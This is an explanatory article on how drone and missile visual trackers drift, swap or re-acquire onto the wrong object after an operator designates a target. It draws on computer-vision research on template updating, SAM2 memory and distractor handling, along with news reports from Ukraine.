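# How weapons lose a designated target and lock onto the wrong object

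## How an operator's choice becomes a machine's lock

A guided weapon corrects its course after launch, so it needs a continuously updated estimate of its target's direction. For decades a person supplied much of that estimate by steering the missile or keeping a sight on the target until impact. Many current weapons leave the last part of this work to software. A person marks one object in a camera image, a program follows that object from frame to frame, and the weapon steers toward whatever position the program calculates. Small attack drones have made this arrangement common. A defence source told Janes (2026) that Ukraine's forces deployed more than 10,000 Hornets, a type of drone with optical tracking, in the three months to September 2026.

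If such a weapon's program leaves the marked object and settles on a different one, the steering still works and carries the weapon into the second object. A *wrong-object strike* is a strike on anything other than the object the operator designated, whether the cause is a software error, a broken fin or something else. Software errors also matter because governments that field these weapons say that a human makes the decision to strike. That statement covers the object actually struck only if it is the one the operator marked.

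*Target designation* is an operator's marking of a particular object to strike. A *tracker* is software that takes an object's position in one video frame and estimates its position in each later frame. A missile's *seeker*, the sensor in its nose and the associated processing, supplies the direction to the target. Seekers use visible light, heat, radar or the reflection of a laser that someone holds on the target, and those that form an image usually contain a tracker. A tracker or seeker has a *lock* when it indicates that it is following an object, whether or not that object is the right one. *Terminal guidance* is automatic steering over the last part of the flight, after the operator has designated the target.

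### From the mark on the screen to the steering

Computer scientists call the tracker's task "generic object tracking". *Rethinking Generic Object Tracking Toward Human-Level Perceptual Intelligence* (Chen, 2026) gives the current definition, in which the tracker starts with one box around an arbitrary object in the first frame and must locate that object throughout the video, as the frames arrive. The object may be of a kind that was absent from the tracker's training data. Nearly all the published research uses civilian video of people, animals and cars. A weapon's tracker faces the same task, but its picture changes faster as the weapon closes in, so the qualitative findings from civilian video apply to weapons more reliably than the measured figures do.

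On a drone, locking begins when an operator sees something in the video they have a reason to strike and draws a box around it or taps on it. The box can also come from a detector, a program trained to find every object of some kind, such as faces or people. *A Survey of Appearance Models in Visual Object Tracking* (2013) lists both methods as ways to start a tracker. A weapon can combine them by having the detector propose boxes and the operator accept one.

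The tracker then stores a *target model*, which is everything it keeps about the target's appearance. This may be an image patch (a template), features that a neural network has learned to extract, or a memory of past frames. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *VPTracker*, write the dominant design in three lines. Without the text description that their own variant adds, the lines are:

$$T = \mathrm{Crop}(I_1, B_1)$$

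$$S_t = \mathrm{Crop}(I_t, B_{t-1}), \quad t = 2, \dots, N$$

$$B_t = M(T, S_t)$$

In the first frame $I_1$, the program cuts out a template $T$ along the operator's box $B_1$. In each later frame $I_t$, it cuts out a search area $S_t$, the previous frame's box enlarged by some factor. The function $M$ compares the template with the search area and returns the new box $B_t$.

The operator affects these equations only through $B_1$. From the third frame on, where the program searches depends on its own previous answer, and no term represents the target's true position. If $B_{t-1}$ is on a neighbouring vehicle and the right vehicle lies outside the crop, the right vehicle is not among the candidates, and no improvement to $M$ can recover it in that frame.

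Older trackers had parts that a researcher could replace one at a time. Wang, Shi and colleagues did this in *Understanding and Diagnosing Visual Tracking Systems* (2015), using a benchmark of 50 videos. In their breakdown, the motion model proposes candidate regions near the target's last position, the feature extractor turns each region into numbers, and the observation model computes the probability that each region is the target. The tracker picks the most probable region. A fourth part, the updater, decides when to revise the target model, and these revisions are the main source of errors that build up slowly. Some systems add a fifth part that combines the answers of several trackers.

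In the 2015 ranking, the feature extractor mattered most. Replacing plain grey pixel values with edge directions and colour improved the basic tracker by more than 20%, while a more powerful scoring method gave no benefit once the features were good. Current trackers learn features and scoring together, so the ranking doesn't describe them, but it still shows how much depends on the way the patch is encoded. Two objects encoded as nearly the same numbers will get nearly the same score, however different they look to a person.

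Wang, Shi and colleagues also described a trade-off in the size of the search area. A tracker loses fast targets if the area is too small, but a larger area contains more *distractors*, things the tracker could mistake for the target. The trade-off remained ten years later, when Wang, Zhou and colleagues had a large vision-language model search the whole frame instead of a crop. This helped it find targets that had moved far or vanished for a while, but also exposed it to more distractors. To counter this, they drew the previous box onto the picture as a hint about where to search first, which raised an overlap score slightly, from 64.3 to 64.9 out of 100.

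Many of the strongest recent trackers keep several frames instead of a single template. *Distractor-Aware Memory-Based Visual Object Tracking* (Videnović, Kristan and Lukežič, 2025) describes the memory of SAM2, a video model that several of these trackers build on. The memory holds the first frame, with the outline the user supplied, and the six most recent frames, with outlines the model drew. At 30 frames a second, those six frames cover a fifth of a second. For each new frame, the model produces three candidate outlines, estimates how well each fits, and outputs the one with the highest estimate.

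A rule that picks the best candidate will always pick something, even when the target is absent, unless its designers give it a way to report that absence. SAM2 can do this by returning an empty outline. A high confidence score is weak protection against following the wrong object. *Towards More Flexible and Accurate Object Tracking with Natural Language* (Wang, Shu and colleagues, 2021) shows a tracker called SiamRPN++ giving confidence scores above 0.9 in frames where its box lay on the wrong object. A lock therefore doesn't establish that the tracker is following the correct target.

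In the last step, the position of the box in the picture gives a direction relative to the camera, and the steering turns the weapon accordingly. The steering receives only this direction, so it responds the same way whether the box holds a truck or the shed behind it.

### What the box leaves out

An operator may choose a vehicle because armed men got into it a minute ago, or because someone on the radio described it. The tracker receives none of this information, only a rectangle of pixels.

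The rectangle describes the object only loosely. De Ath and Everson (2018), in *Visual Object Tracking*, estimate that background fills up to 30% of a typical starting box. Paul, Danelljan and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Visual Tracking by Segmentation*, point out that it can fill more than half when the object fits a rectangle badly. The box can also cut off parts of the object. A person drawing it around a walker, for example, may leave out an outstretched arm to include less background. The tracker has no label showing which pixels belong to the target. De Ath and Everson were concerned with trackers that follow an object as a set of small parts, because a part that starts on the background stays behind when the object moves.

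The box can also leave unclear which object the operator meant. Wang, Shu and colleagues give the example of a box on a person riding a bicycle, which may stand for the bicycle or the rider's lower body. A box drawn for a weapon might similarly cover a gun and the trailer under it, and the ambiguity does no harm until the two separate.

They propose adding words, and one of their examples is "The player who controls the ball". A tracker following this instruction must switch players whenever possession changes, but the same switch is an error for a tracker that started from a box around the first player. Whether a switch is an error therefore depends on what the person meant, which a box does not record. A military operator, for example, may want one particular truck or whichever truck is carrying the launcher.

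When an operator designates a target in words, the description may be true only of the first frame, as with "the first girl from left to right on the stage." Wang, Zhou and colleagues found that their model could then choose a similar-looking person without the target's previous position as a hint. Such descriptions also concern looks and place, so they would not tell a tracker that the men had climbed out of the truck and walked away.

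### Before launch, after launch, and without a link

A weapon can lock onto its target before or after launch. In *lock-on before launch*, the seeker locks on while the weapon is still on its launcher or aircraft, so the crew can compare the seeker's picture with their own before they fire. In *lock-on after launch*, the seeker locks on in flight, which lets aircraft carry missiles inside the body, where they show up less on radar. Wikipedia's *Lock-on after launch* explains that a helmet sight, radar or infrared camera on the aircraft cues the missile, and simple inertial guidance, which measures the missile's own motion, directs it to the search area. Because the target may move in the meantime and the missile's estimate of its own position is imperfect, the target is somewhat off the predicted spot when the seeker first searches for it. If another object is nearer to that spot, the seeker's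 first lock can be on that object instead.

Camera drones do not fit this division well. The pilot marks the target in the drone's own picture, but does so minutes after launch, which makes this lock-on after launch. Whether a person saw the picture in which the lock began matters more for determining who chose the object than whether the lock came before or after launch.

It also matters whether a person can still see the target after marking it. According to a Business Insider article relayed by the Ukrainian news agency UNIAN, a person in Ukraine usually selects the target and marks it for the drone's camera and guidance software, and the drone can continue toward it if jamming then cuts the video or the command channel. *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* describes this more exactly than most accounts, stating that such drones "lock onto the image of a target". Euromaidan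 Press reported in *Ukraine's terminal guidance FPV drone bypasses Russian jamming in new footage* on a Russian intercept of one drone's video, which shows the drone locking on and continuing its attack after losing its signal.

Jamming is only one cause of a lost link. Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator who analyses lessons learned for a Ukrainian drone regiment, told Business Insider that steep dives and hard manoeuvres can break a Hornet's connection to Starlink satellites. The steep dive usually comes at the end of the flight, so the operator may lose the picture when they most want it.

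The tracker runs on board, so losing the link completely doesn't affect the lock, but the operator can no longer notice if the tracking box slides onto another vehicle. An operator who loses only the command channel can see the error but not stop it, and one who loses only the video can still abort but has no sign of a reason to. Designers choose what the weapon does when the link breaks. The Blaze interceptor drone from the Latvian company Origin Robotics destroys itself, according to UNIAN, whereas a drone with target lock flies on.

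### Four ways to strike the wrong thing

In *track drift*, the lock slides gradually from the designated object to its background or to something beside it. For a while the box covers part of the target and part of, for example, a wall, and an operator with a working picture may see it happening. In a *track swap*, the lock jumps suddenly from the designated object to another object. Researchers who track many objects at once call this an identity switch. Papers on tracking a single object often use "drift" for both, as Videnović and colleagues do when they write of drift toward distractors. A swap can be harder for an operator to notice, because it can happen between one frame and the next and leave a box that fits the new object well.

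*Occlusion*, in which smoke, foliage, terrain, buildings or other objects partly or completely hide the target, can make a tracker lose its lock. *Re-acquisition*, which computer-vision papers call re-detection, is locking on again after such a loss. It goes wrong when the tracker locks onto something else. Chen notes that smoke, occlusion, small size, fast motion and lookalikes often act together, and that a tracker which updates its target model from bad frames accumulates errors that make recovery harder once the target reappears.

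A harmless example comes from a Scottish football match between Inverness Caledonian Thistle and Ayr United in October 2020. An automatic Pixellot camera was streaming the match to supporters whom Covid rules kept out of the ground, and it intermittently followed the bald head of the linesman John McCrossan instead of the ball (STV News, *Camera confuses linesman's bald head for ball during match*, 2020). Viewers missed the build-up to Ayr's goal, according to the Inverness Courier's *Inverness Caley Thistle fans puzzled after unmanned camera followed linesman's head*. The league spoke of "a few brief instances", while one angry supporter claimed to have seen the ball for only half the match. In a statement to The Verge, relayed in *AI's Confusion Over a Bald Head* (Forziati, 2020), Pixellot attributed the error to the resemblance between head and ball, a camera angle that made the head appear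 to be inside the pitch, and the ball's yellow colour.

The example is limited because no operator had drawn a box around that ball, and the camera was programmed to follow the match ball as a type of object. The news reports also don't make clear which failure occurred. If the software jumped straight from the ball to the head, it was a swap; if it lost the ball first and then mistook the head for it, it was a wrong re-acquisition. Either way, the commentator had to tell viewers what was happening, and he could because he was there to see it.

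The fourth failure, misidentification, happens before tracking begins. If an operator mistakes a minibus for a troop carrier and marks it, a weapon that works correctly will hit the minibus. This is a grave error, but it is not a wrong-object strike, because the weapon hit the object the operator designated. It belongs to the study of how people identify targets, while the other three failures, drift, swap and wrong re-acquisition, occur between marking and impact.

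The line between the operator's choice and the machine's lock is not always clear, because software can designate the wrong object itself. *Joint Visual Grounding and Tracking with Natural Language Specification* (2023) describes a tracker that was given only the words "Zebra running on the grass with other zebras". It marked the wrong zebra in the first frame and failed for the whole video, but it followed the right one when given a clearer description or a box around the target. The same error can happen wherever an operator only taps the screen and software draws the box.

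After a strike, the four failures can look alike. A burnt-out bus could mean that the operator marked the bus or that the tracker switched to it from a truck. To tell which happened, an investigator needs the frame in which the operator made the mark and the boxes the tracker reported afterwards. If the link was down during the final dive, the last of those boxes may have existed only on board the weapon.

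## Drift: how updating the stored image moves the lock

The image patch inside the operator's box gives the tracker one view of the target, from one distance and in one light. A vehicle that turns shows a side that wasn't in the box, and one that drives under trees looks darker. The target also grows in the image as the weapon approaches. At a constant closing speed, its apparent size doubles each time the remaining flight time halves. A truck that was twenty pixels wide when the operator marked it shows windows, wheels and a load by the end, and enlarging the stored patch doesn't add that detail. If the tracker compares every frame only with the original patch, the true target eventually matches badly, and another part of the scene may match better.

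Refreshing the target model from recent frames solves that problem but causes much track drift. The tracker cuts each new patch at the position it has just calculated, and it has no independent way to check that position. If the box has slipped partly onto a wall, the new model includes some of the wall, which makes the wall a better match in the next frame.

### The template update problem

Matthews, Ishikawa and Baker (2004), in *The Template Update Problem*, studied the dilemma in trackers that store a single image patch. These trackers are now history, but their formulas show exactly where the error enters. Call frame number $n$ of the video $I_n$ and the template in use at that frame $T_n$. A function $W(x;p)$ takes a pixel $x$ of the template to a place in the frame, and the numbers $p$ set the shift, rotation and scale. The tracker looks for the $p$ that makes the squared pixel differences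 smallest:

$$p_n = \arg\min_p \sum_{x \in T_n} \left[ I_n(W(x;p)) - T_n(x) \right]^2$$

What remains is to choose the template for the next frame. With no update, the tracker keeps the first one:

$$T_{n+1}(x) = T_1(x)$$

With an update from every frame, it cuts out whatever it has just matched:

$$T_{n+1}(x) = I_n(W(x;p_n))$$

A tracker that updates its template from every frame accumulates errors, because the best match is rarely exact. If the match is off by a quarter of a pixel, the tracker cuts the new template a quarter of a pixel off. Even a perfect match in the next frame keeps that offset, and any new error adds to it, so after $n$ frames the offset is the sum of all $n$ errors. If each error is a quarter of a pixel and the directions are random, the errors partly cancel, and 300 of them (ten seconds at 30 frames a second) typically add up to about four pixels. If they all point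 the same way, perhaps because the target is steadily turning, they add up to 75 pixels. The matching score doesn't reveal this drift, because each template comes from the previous frame and closely resembles the current one.

Matthews and his co-authors proposed a correction that keeps the first template as a reference. The tracker finds $p_n$ as before, then starts from that position and searches again, this time with $T_1$. Call the second result $p_n^*$. The rule is then:

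$$T_{n+1}(x) = \begin{cases} I_n(W(x;p_n^*)) & \text{if } \lVert p_n^* - p_n \rVert \le \varepsilon \\ T_n(x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The small threshold $\varepsilon$ blocks the update when the two searches disagree, since a disagreement suggests that something has gone wrong.

In a 2003 conference version of the paper, Matthews and colleagues ran all three rules on a 972-frame video of a car. With no updates, the tracker lost the car after frame 312. Updating from every frame did worse, and the template had drifted off the car by about frame 200. The corrected rule followed the car to the end. They call this result typical, but one video is weak evidence. They also started the tracker from 50 randomly displaced positions in each frame and counted how often it returned to the car. The corrected rule succeeded far more often than the fixed template. They left updating from every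 frame out of the graph because, after a few frames, many of its trials still settled on a match but none settled on the correct place.

The correction works only while the target still looks something like it did in the first frame. Real searches move step by step from a starting point and stop at the first good fit, and the recent template helps by supplying a better starting point. If the computer could always find the best match in the whole image, the corrected rule would give exactly the same answer as the fixed template. If a weapon designates a vehicle from behind and then comes round to its side, the two searches would probably disagree, and the template would stop updating.

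### A running average and a two-second occlusion

Later trackers softened the update by blending. They mix a small share of each new patch into the model they already have:

$$\text{new model} = (1 - r) \times \text{old model} + r \times \text{current patch}$$

*Learning the Model Update for Siamese Trackers* (Zhang, Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues, 2019) describes this running average as the long-standing standard for updating during tracking. *Region-filtering Correlation Tracking* (2018) gives 0.02 as the conventional value of $r$. The tracker in *High-Speed Tracking with Kernelized Correlation Filters* (2014) adds every frame to the average, and to keep it simple, its designers deliberately left out any check for failure.

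Suppose a truck drives behind a wall and the box stays on the wall. With $r = 0.02$, each frame multiplies the old model's share by 0.98. After 34 frames, $0.98^{34} \approx 0.50$, so about half of the model is wall. After 60 frames, or two seconds at 30 frames a second, $0.98^{60} \approx 0.30$, so about 70 percent is wall.

The halfway point matters, as a simplified calculation shows. Let $a$ be the share of truck left in the model, and let $s$ be the similarity between the truck patch and the wall patch, on a scale where each patch scores 1 against itself. When the truck comes out, the model gives it a score of $a + (1-a)s$ and gives the wall a score of $as + (1-a)$. The difference is

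$$(2a - 1)(1 - s)$$

This is positive only while $a$ is above one half. After 34 frames the wall scores higher than the truck, however little it looks like one. Real trackers of this kind also learn to give low scores to the target's surroundings, so the exact frame will differ, but an occlusion of a second or two is enough to put the lock at risk.

A smaller $r$ delays the takeover. At 0.01, a typical value according to Zhang and colleagues, the halfway point moves to about 69 frames. But a rate low enough to preserve the stored image through a long occlusion makes the model just as slow to learn the truck's appearance when it turns, because the model can't distinguish a new side of the truck from a wall.

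Zhang and colleagues also point out that the update rate is the same for every video, every moment and every part of the patch, so when a bush covers the lower half of a vehicle, the tracker can't update the upper half alone. They add that a tracker that has drifted can't recover, partly because it no longer has the first template, the only one certain to show the target.

*Region-filtering Correlation Tracking* addresses that last point by giving the first frame extra weight in the average. With the paper's example values, the first frame would supply about 38 percent of the model after 60 frames with the target hidden, compared with 30 percent under the ordinary rule, so the wall would still outweigh the target in the model.

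Zhang and colleagues replaced the formula with a small neural network. It receives the first template, the accumulated template and the newest one, and outputs a correction to the first. They cut the newest templates for training from where a working tracker had placed its box, errors included, because a network trained on perfectly placed templates would learn to expect almost no change from the newest one. The learned update raised the success score of an existing tracker, DaSiamRPN, by 3.9 points on TrackingNet, a large collection of test videos.

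### Memory that stores its own output

SAM2, the video model from the previous section, stores the first frame and the six latest ones separately instead of averaging them. It keeps the first frame for the whole video, so an occlusion can't degrade that image as it can a running average. The other six frames are stored with outlines that SAM2 drew itself. Alansari, Naseer and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rethinking Memory Design in SAM-Based Visual Object Tracking* that each new entry replaces the oldest, regardless of how good the outlines are.

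The memory can therefore become wrong much faster than an average can. If a target disappears for just a quarter of a second, all six recent entries can lack a correct view of it. The memory can also recover quickly, because six good frames replace six bad ones, but SAM2 has to outline the target correctly in those frames while the bad entries are still influencing it.

*SAMITE* (2025), a paper on a modified version of SAM2, traces one such failure frame by frame in a video of two boys dribbling basketballs. The ball that SAM2.1 is following is partly hidden in frame 144 and completely hidden in frames 145 and 146. In frame 147 the tracker outlines the other boy's ball, which is easier to see. At frame 149, its memory holds frame 1 and frames 143 to 148, including the four bad ones (144 to 147), and it follows the wrong ball. The modified version compares recent frames with reliable ones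 before choosing which to use. It picks frames 1, 119, 124, 125, 142, 143 and 148, and gets frame 149 right. Both results came from the same underlying network and the same video, with only the choice of stored frames changed.

### What the remedies gain

Most remedies from 2025 and 2026 change what a SAM2 tracker stores without changing the trained network. Alansari, Naseer and colleagues tested several of them on the same videos. The table shows results for the largest version of each SAM2 tracker and for SAM3, SAM2's successor. The scores are roughly the average overlap between the tracker's box and the true one, out of 100. LaSOT consists of long videos, TNL2K has many abrupt changes and irregular movements, and GOT-10k has a wide variety of objects.

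| Tracker | What it stores besides the first frame | LaSOT | TNL2K | GOT-10k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAM2 | Every recent frame | 68.5 | 56.7 | 80.8 |
| SAMURAI | Recent frames with high scores that also fit the predicted motion | 74.2 | 50.6 | 81.7 |
| SAMITE | The previous frame and those most like it and the first | 74.7 | 61.7 | 80.3 |
| HiM2SAM | Confident recent frames, with a separate long-term store | 75.1 | 60.4 | 74.2 |
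| SAM3 | Only frames where the target seems clearly present | 74.7 | 64.2 | 84.5 |

Storing frames selectively helps on long videos. All three modified SAM2 trackers gain about six points on LaSOT, where a wrong entry has the most time to cause errors. But SAMURAI loses six points on TNL2K, and HiM2SAM loses more than six on GOT-10k. A rule that rejects bad frames in one kind of video can reject good frames in another. SAMURAI, for instance, predicts the target's position by assuming steady motion, and it goes wrong when the target moves irregularly. A diving, manoeuvring drone makes even a parked vehicle move irregularly across the picture, so SAMURAI's loss is probably more relevant to weapons than its gain.

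The SAM3 row reflects both a change in storage rules and stronger image processing. To separate these effects, Alansari and colleagues put the older storage rules into SAM3. On LaSOT, the rule from SAMITE raised the score from 74.7 to 77.4, while those from HiM2SAM and SAMURAI added a point or less. On GOT-10k, all three lowered the score by up to 0.6. Some of these results are provisional, according to the preprint, but they suggest that better image processing removes part of the problem and that storage rules still matter for long videos.

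*MUTrack* (Wu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a tracker that doesn't build on SAM2 and that separates short-term from long-term memory. Its short-term memory is a queue of four sets of features from the latest frames. For long-term memory, the tracker saves the patch inside its box at every frame, then picks three patches spread evenly over everything it has saved. It also keeps using the first template. The basic tracker scored 72.9 on GOT-10k. Adding the parts one at a time raised this to 74.8 with short-term memory, 75.6 with a map of where the target had been in the stored patches, and 78.1 with long-term memory. On LaSOT, the same additions together raised the score less, from 70.9 to 72.3.

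MUTrack saves its patches without any confidence check, to save computing time, and relies on spacing them evenly across the track to keep quality up. Using the three most recent patches instead lowered its GOT-10k score from 78.1 to 76.3. Spacing should help when, for example, a target is hidden for the last two seconds of a twenty-second track. The three most recent patches then all show the obstacle, while evenly spaced ones mostly come from the eighteen seconds when the target was visible. Spacing stops helping once the lock has been wrong for most of the track, because most of the saved patches then show the wrong thing. This would happen to a weapon that goes wrong early in a short lock.

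### When the tracker is confidently wrong

The most common safeguard is a gate that lets the tracker update its target model only when its confidence is high. This works well when low confidence and error occur together, as they often do in smoke or blur. But confidence can also drop while the tracker is following the correct target, for example because the target has just turned. The gate then blocks the update needed to match the target's new appearance. A strict enough gate prevents the model from updating at all.

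The gate doesn't block a wrong update when the tracker's confidence is high. In SAM2, for example, a crisp outline of the neighbouring truck can earn a high score. *SENTRY* (Alansari, Michael and colleagues, 2026) identifies this reliance on confidence alone as the main cause of drift in SAM2 trackers under occlusion, fast motion and distractors. SAM3's rule is stricter but still based on confidence, and the 2025 comparison describes it as insufficient for long occlusions and for telling similar objects apart.

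One confident mistake can also make the next one more likely. Once a patch of the wrong truck is in the model, that truck scores higher, so more of its patches pass the gate. If the right truck comes back into view, it now matches less well than before, so the gate will keep its patches out of the model and the error will persist.

A better check needs evidence other than the current score. SENTRY, which can be added to existing SAM2 trackers, collects several candidate outlines in each frame and follows each one backwards through the previous ten frames. It compares each backward path with the path the tracker has recently reported and with the paths of other nearby objects. It stores only the outline whose path best matches the target's. Added to the largest SAM2, it raised the LaSOT score from 68.5 to 70.2 and the TNL2K score from 56.7 to 57.9. Added to SAMURAI, it raised the TNL2K score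 from 50.6 to 59.6, more than reversing the drop shown in the table. It slowed SAM2 from 44.0 to 32.8 frames a second on an Nvidia A100, a data-centre processor much more powerful than anything a small drone is likely to carry.

SENTRY still uses the tracker's own recent output as its reference. If the lock moved to another truck more than ten frames ago (a third of a second at 30 frames a second), the recent path belongs to the wrong truck, which will pass the check. A lock that slides slowly from a vehicle to the trailer beside it may also pass at every step, because each outline agrees with the one before. Searching further back isn't an easy fix, since the LaSOT score fell from 70.2 to 69.2 when Alansari and colleagues lengthened the backward search from ten frames to thirty.

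A tracker can also wait before adding a frame to its long-term memory. *OAMVOS* (2026) describes a tracker that rates each provisional prediction on appearance, motion and shape as well as on the network's own score. Even a frame that rates well is not added at once, so a mistake that shows up within the next few frames need not become permanent, though the delay doesn't help if the wrong prediction keeps rating well.

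The checks so far all rely on what the tracker has already stored or reported. *Detector-in-the-Loop Tracking* (2026), a paper on medical video, adds a separate detector to help track the glottic opening, the gap between the vocal cords. The detector looks for the opening without using the tracker's memory. When the system registers drift, it replaces all of SAM2's memory with a new entry based on the detector's box. This breaks the loop because the new entry does not depend on the old mistakes. The method suits the throat, which has only one glottic opening. On a road with five similar trucks, a truck detector could move a drifting lock from a wall back onto a truck, but it could not identify which of the five the operator had marked.

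## Similar objects nearby and the swap to the wrong one

A tracker following one of five similar trucks on a road can switch to the wrong one even with a clean target model and a clear view. Another truck only has to match the model slightly better in a single frame.

### Two peaks in one score map

A tracker searches for the target by comparing its target model with every position in the search area and giving each position a score. Laid out as a picture, the scores form a *score map*, which many papers call a response map. A simple tracker that stores one patch $T$ and searches an area $S$ computes the score at position $u$ as

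$$R(u) = \sum_{x} T(x)\, S(u + x)$$

Here $x$ runs over the patch, and the sum is large where the normalised values in $T$ and $S$ agree. The tracker puts its new box where $R$ is highest. *DR²Track* (2020), a paper on tracking from drones, follows this rule and treats the other local maxima as signs of distractors, though most are too low to matter.

*Improving Model Drift for Robust Object Tracking* (2019) describes the ideal response map for a tracker as having only one peak. Hu, Zhou and colleagues write in *SPSTracker* (2019) that many trackers learn on the assumption of one smooth peak centred on the target, but other objects and background noise add smaller peaks. *Shallow Cue Guided Deep Visual Tracking via Mixed Models* (2018) shows this in a video of deer, where the map has two peak areas as the tracked deer approaches a similar one.

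The rule picks the highest peak, however small its lead. Suppose the right truck scores 0.80 and a similar truck beside it scores 0.77. The right truck turns a little and its score falls to 0.76. The other truck still scores 0.77, so the box jumps to it, and the next frame's search area is centred there. Many trackers also lower the scores of positions far from the last box, because objects move little between frames. This favours the right truck until the jump and the wrong truck afterwards.

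The second peak is often visible before it overtakes the first, so several researchers have tried to use it as a warning. *Shallow Cue Guided Deep Visual Tracking* computes extra maps for parts of the target, discards any part map with more than one strong peak, and takes a vote among the remaining maps. *Efficient Multi-level Correlating for Visual Tracking* (2018) describes a tracker that re-examines the strongest peaks, but cautions that re-examining too many similar objects can itself cause errors. *Robust Correlation Tracking via Multi-channel Fused Features and Reliable Response Map* (2020) relies on the experimental observation that the real target's peak tends to change gradually, while a false one is steep and abrupt. That should help against a sudden glint, but less against a truck that has driven beside the target since the operator marked it, because the truck's peak also changes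 gradually.

Another warning sign is a drop in the peak-to-sidelobe ratio, which measures how far the highest peak stands above the rest of the map. A strong second peak lowers the ratio. But if the tracker has locked onto the wrong truck, the ratio recovers once the two trucks separate, because the map around the wrong truck again has a single tall peak.

### Why members of one class look alike to a network

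A network learns to find vehicles from pictures in which people have outlined them. Its training penalises it for missing a truck or for reporting a shed as a truck, but never for confusing two trucks. A good truck detector has to ignore details, such as a dent or a tarpaulin, that distinguish one truck from another. Chou, Bui and colleagues (2026) report in *Detector-Integrated Multi-Cue Association for Occlusion-Aware UAV Multi-Object Tracking* that such training encourages the detector to encode all objects of a class in similar ways, often too similar to tell different vehicles apart.

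Chou and colleagues therefore added a second training goal. Their network turns each vehicle $i$ into a list of 64 numbers $e_i$, scaled to length 1, and the product $S_{ij} = e_i^{\top} e_j$ measures how alike two lists are, with 1 for identical ones. The added penalty is

$$L = \operatorname*{mean}_{\text{same vehicle}} (1 - S_{ij}) \; + \operatorname*{mean}_{\text{different vehicles}} \max(0,\, S_{ij} - m)$$

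The first term increases the similarity between pictures of the same vehicle, and the second reduces the similarity between pictures of different vehicles until it falls to the margin $m$.

This training can only use differences that appear in the pixels. *Correlation-Aware Deep Tracking* (2022) gives an example from a basketball video. In frame 214, another player in green looks so much like the target that, according to the paper, even a person couldn't tell them apart, so a high score for the wrong player is reasonable. In frame 464, a white number on the clothes distinguishes the target from a similar player. The paper's tracker gets that frame right, and the three trackers it is compared with get it wrong. Better encoding therefore helps only when the picture contains a distinguishing detail.

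### A lookalike six pixels from the prediction

Position is the other evidence a tracker has, and it can point to the wrong object. Take a single row of pixels. A truck was driving to the right, and the tracker, assuming steady speed, predicts that its centre is now at pixel 112. The truck has braked and is at pixel 100. A similar truck stands at pixel 118. The distances from the prediction are

$$|100 - 112| = 12, \qquad |118 - 112| = 6$$

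so position alone selects the lookalike. Measuring overlap makes the error worse. If all the boxes are 10 pixels wide, the lookalike's box shares 4 pixels with the predicted box, out of 16 that the two cover together, for an overlap of 0.25. The right truck's box doesn't touch the predicted box at all.

Appearance therefore has to outweigh position. Chou and colleagues combine the evidence in a weighted sum, and a simplified version shows how much work appearance must do. Let $a$ be the difference in appearance from the target model, from 0 to 1, let $\lambda$ be the weight on appearance, and divide the distance $d$ by 20 pixels to bring it to a similar scale:

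$$C = (1 - \lambda)\,\frac{d}{20} + \lambda a$$

The tracker chooses the object with the lower cost $C$. The right truck wins only if

$$a_{\text{lookalike}} - a_{\text{right}} > 0.3 \cdot \frac{1 - \lambda}{\lambda}$$

With equal weights, the lookalike must differ from the model by at least 0.3 more than the right truck does, which is a large gap for two vehicles of the same make. A larger $\lambda$ reduces the gap needed, but then a shadow across the right truck can make the tracker lose it.

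At long range, a tracker has few pixels from which to judge an object's appearance. A camera with 1,920 pixels across a 60-degree view has 32 pixels per degree. Seen from the side, a truck 7 metres long and 3 metres high covers about 13 by 5.5 of those pixels at 1,000 metres, or roughly 70 in all, and about 51 by 22 at 250 metres, or roughly 1,100. If the tracker's box is one pixel row too low at the longer range, almost a fifth of it shows road instead of truck. Chou and colleagues note that vehicles in drone video often occupy only tens of pixels, and that background, blur and a misplaced box then easily affect the encoding. The picture improves as the weapon approaches, but if the lock swapped to another truck at long range, the added detail is of the wrong truck.

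In this example, following both trucks would make it possible to tell them apart by position. Suppose a second track has followed the stationary lookalike and predicts it at pixel 118. Matching each prediction to the right object gives a total distance of $12 + 0 = 12$ pixels, while swapping the two gives $6 + 18 = 24$. Software that tracks many objects routinely picks the pairing with the smaller total. KeepTrack, a 2021 tracker, applies a similar idea to a single target by also following the objects that resemble it, but Videnović and colleagues observe that it depends on accurate detection. A lookalike that has just come into view has no track yet, so the target's track can still be matched to it.

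### Identity switches among vehicles seen from the air

Chou and colleagues tested these kinds of evidence on 20 drone videos of traffic from the UAVDT collection, counting identity switches. Their tracker made 179 switches using overlap alone, 194 using predicted motion alone, and 224 using appearance alone, even though the appearance network had been through the identity training described above. With the best mixture of all three, it made 172. The researchers chose the mixture's weights on the test videos, which they acknowledge may favour the result.

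Switch counts varied more widely among other trackers using the same detector. ByteTrack and OC-SORT, which rely on motion and overlap, made 139 and 153 switches. BoT-SORT and DeepSORT, which run a separate appearance network, made 382 and 416. SORT, an older, simpler tracker that also ignores appearance, made 941, so leaving appearance out isn't enough by itself to keep switches low. The counts cover every vehicle in 20 videos and can't be converted to a rate per lock.

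These counts also mix two outcomes that matter differently for a weapon. A tracker of many vehicles can give a vehicle its neighbour's number, which is a swap, or a new number, which means it lost the vehicle and started again. In a separate test, Chou and colleagues used two videos of three vehicles passing under a bridge. ByteTrack, which had the lowest count on UAVDT, gave a new number to one vehicle in the first video and to all three in the second. DeepSORT kept the original numbers for all three in the second video. A vehicle that spends several frames under a bridge may come out away from its predicted position, and then only its appearance can link it to the old track.

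*A Topology-Aware Spatiotemporal Handover Framework for Continuous Multi-UAV Tracking* (2026) reports that matching vehicles by appearance frequently fails in aerial monitoring, because similar models look indistinguishable from directly overhead. It instead links each vehicle leaving one drone's view to a vehicle entering the next drone's view, which works for a chain of drones watching a road but not for a single camera in a dive. An attacking drone also changes altitude throughout its final approach, which can cause further tracking errors. *HDST-GNN* (2026) shows ByteTrack frequently switching identities in drone video, both after pedestrians have been partly hidden and while the drone changes altitude over a group of vehicles.

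### A memory for lookalikes

Videnović, Lukežič and Kristan (2025), in *A Distractor-Aware Memory for Visual Object Tracking with SAM2*, found that in the frames before a failure, the lookalike already appears among the candidate outlines that SAM2 draws and rejects. Their modified tracker, DAM4SAM, uses these rejected outlines before the tracker switches to the lookalike, and it does not require retraining the network. In February 2026 Videnović and colleagues announced that the *International Journal of Computer Vision* had accepted a longer version.

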